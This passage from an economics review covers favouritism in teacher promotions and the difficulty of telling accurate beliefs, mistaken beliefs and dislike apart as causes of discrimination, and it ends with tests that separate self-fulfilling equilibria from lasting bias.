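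Li asked teachers in 2018 to choose among anonymous applicants, worked out which qualifications they valued, and used that standard to judge which past promotions they would have seen as unfair. Li measured teaching by value-added, a teacher's estimated effect on students' test scores. In a year when a promotion decision showed a typical degree of bias, the value-added of teachers who had not applied fell by 0.35 standard deviations, and they became 16 percent more likely to quit. The effects lasted at least three years. Applicants showed no average change, because favoured applicants improved by about as much as rejected ones declined.

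Li attributes the decline in teaching to anger on behalf of colleagues. Discouragement over promotion seems an unlikely cause, because the decline was strongest among teachers who already held the highest title and was just as large among teachers with ties to the principal as among those without. An equal decline in both groups lowers the school's results without creating a gap between the groups that could justify the favouritism, much like the head start in the standard tournament.

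Quitting, by contrast, was most likely among good teachers who hoped for promotion and had no tie to the principal, especially when the principal was new and they were still learning whom he or she favoured. This could make the favouritism partly self-fulfilling in a way that most of the models ignore. If the best outsiders leave, the remaining outsiders will be weaker candidates, and a later principal could prefer insiders on merit, though Li does not test this last step.

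The cities also began, at different times, to require principals to show applicants' records to the whole staff. Teachers then reacted more strongly to unfair decisions, principals became less biased, and students' scores on the college entrance exams rose. The measure of unfairness comes from a survey taken after the promotions, so it is reliable only if teachers' standards have stayed much the same since 2001.

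### Accurate beliefs, mistaken beliefs and dislike

Aislinn Bohren and various co-authors have emphasized a problem with most of this evidence. When an employer treats two groups differently, the results of its decisions often can't show whether its beliefs about the groups are accurate.

Phelps's formula makes the difficulty exact. Suppose that a test score and the group average count equally in an employer's estimate of ability, that group A's average is 50, and that promotion requires an estimate of 60. An A worker then needs a score of 70. Consider three employers:

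- One believes that B's average ability is 40, and it is.
- One believes that B's average ability is 40, but it is really 50.
- One knows that B's average ability is 50 but dislikes B workers, and wants 5 extra points of ability from them.

All three require a score of 80 from B workers. Their promotion records would match at every score, so a researcher with only those records could not tell them apart.

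Later performance helps a little in telling the employers apart. Under the first employer, B workers who just qualify have an average ability of 60, the same as A workers who just qualify. Under the other two, such B workers average 65, because those employers turned away B workers who deserved promotion. The gap would show that the standard was unjustified, but not whether error or dislike caused it. Asking employers what they believe could settle that, as could telling them the true average and seeing whether they lower the standard.

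The French supermarkets show how even this can mislead. If a biased manager neglects promoted B workers until they perform like people with an ability of 60, a false belief that their ability is 60 will look accurate.

Experiments can reveal more by controlling what evaluators see. Dianat and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Bohren, Alex Imas and Michael Rosenberg on a large website where users rate one another's posts. The researchers varied the apparent gender and track record of the person posting, so differences in the posts themselves could not explain why raters treated men and women differently. They found evidence that mistaken beliefs drove the discrimination.

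Mistaken beliefs can last because they stop employers from collecting the evidence against them. A later article with the same title as Fryer, Goeree and Holt's, *Experience-Based Discrimination*, models employers who learn about a group only by hiring its members. Employers whose first experience is good hire more of them and soon correct any excess optimism, while those whose first experience is bad hire fewer, learn little and stay pessimistic. The employers who took ten rounds to notice that purple workers had changed were in much the same position.

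In self-fulfilling discrimination, B workers make less effort because the employer has a low opinion of their effort. That opinion is accurate, so the employer would pass any test of accuracy.

### Telling an equilibrium from a lasting bias

If B workers put in less effort and win fewer promotions, they may be caught in a self-fulfilling equilibrium, or they may be responding sensibly to managers who are biased and will stay biased. The two cases look alike in a single year's data, but workers in each should respond differently to change.

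| What changes or varies | Self-fulfilling equilibrium | Lasting bias to which workers respond |
|---|---|---|
| An impartial manager takes over, and workers know it | The gap can persist, because the manager still expects less of B | The gap closes |
| A temporary policy raises everyone's expectations of B | The gap can stay closed afterwards | The gap returns |
| Researchers compare many similar workplaces | A is ahead in some and B in others | The same group is behind wherever the bias exists |

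The first comparison is the most practical, because managers change often. The evidence from both workplaces points towards bias. The cashiers' performance varied with the manager on duty, and the advantage in Chinese schools passed to a different set of teachers when the principal changed. But researchers would also need to know what the workers believed, because Filippin's workers would keep holding back under an impartial manager unless someone convinced them that the manager was impartial.

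The effects of a temporary policy are harder to interpret. In Irvine, the gap returned after every subsidy because firms' expectations had barely moved. Bias was an unlikely cause, since purple was only a colour on a screen and players' stated beliefs explained most of their choices. In field data, the same pattern would look like lasting bias. A returning gap is evidence of bias only if expectations had changed, and few field studies measure expectations.

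The comparison across workplaces worked well in Amsterdam, where each colour came out ahead in half of the sets. Outside the laboratory, women and ethnic minorities are behind in so many workplaces that the pattern looks like bias, but a shared history could have led separate employers to the same equilibrium. Groups without such a history would give a cleaner test. After a merger, for instance, staff from the two old firms still form recognisable groups, but the wider culture creates no expectation about which will do better.
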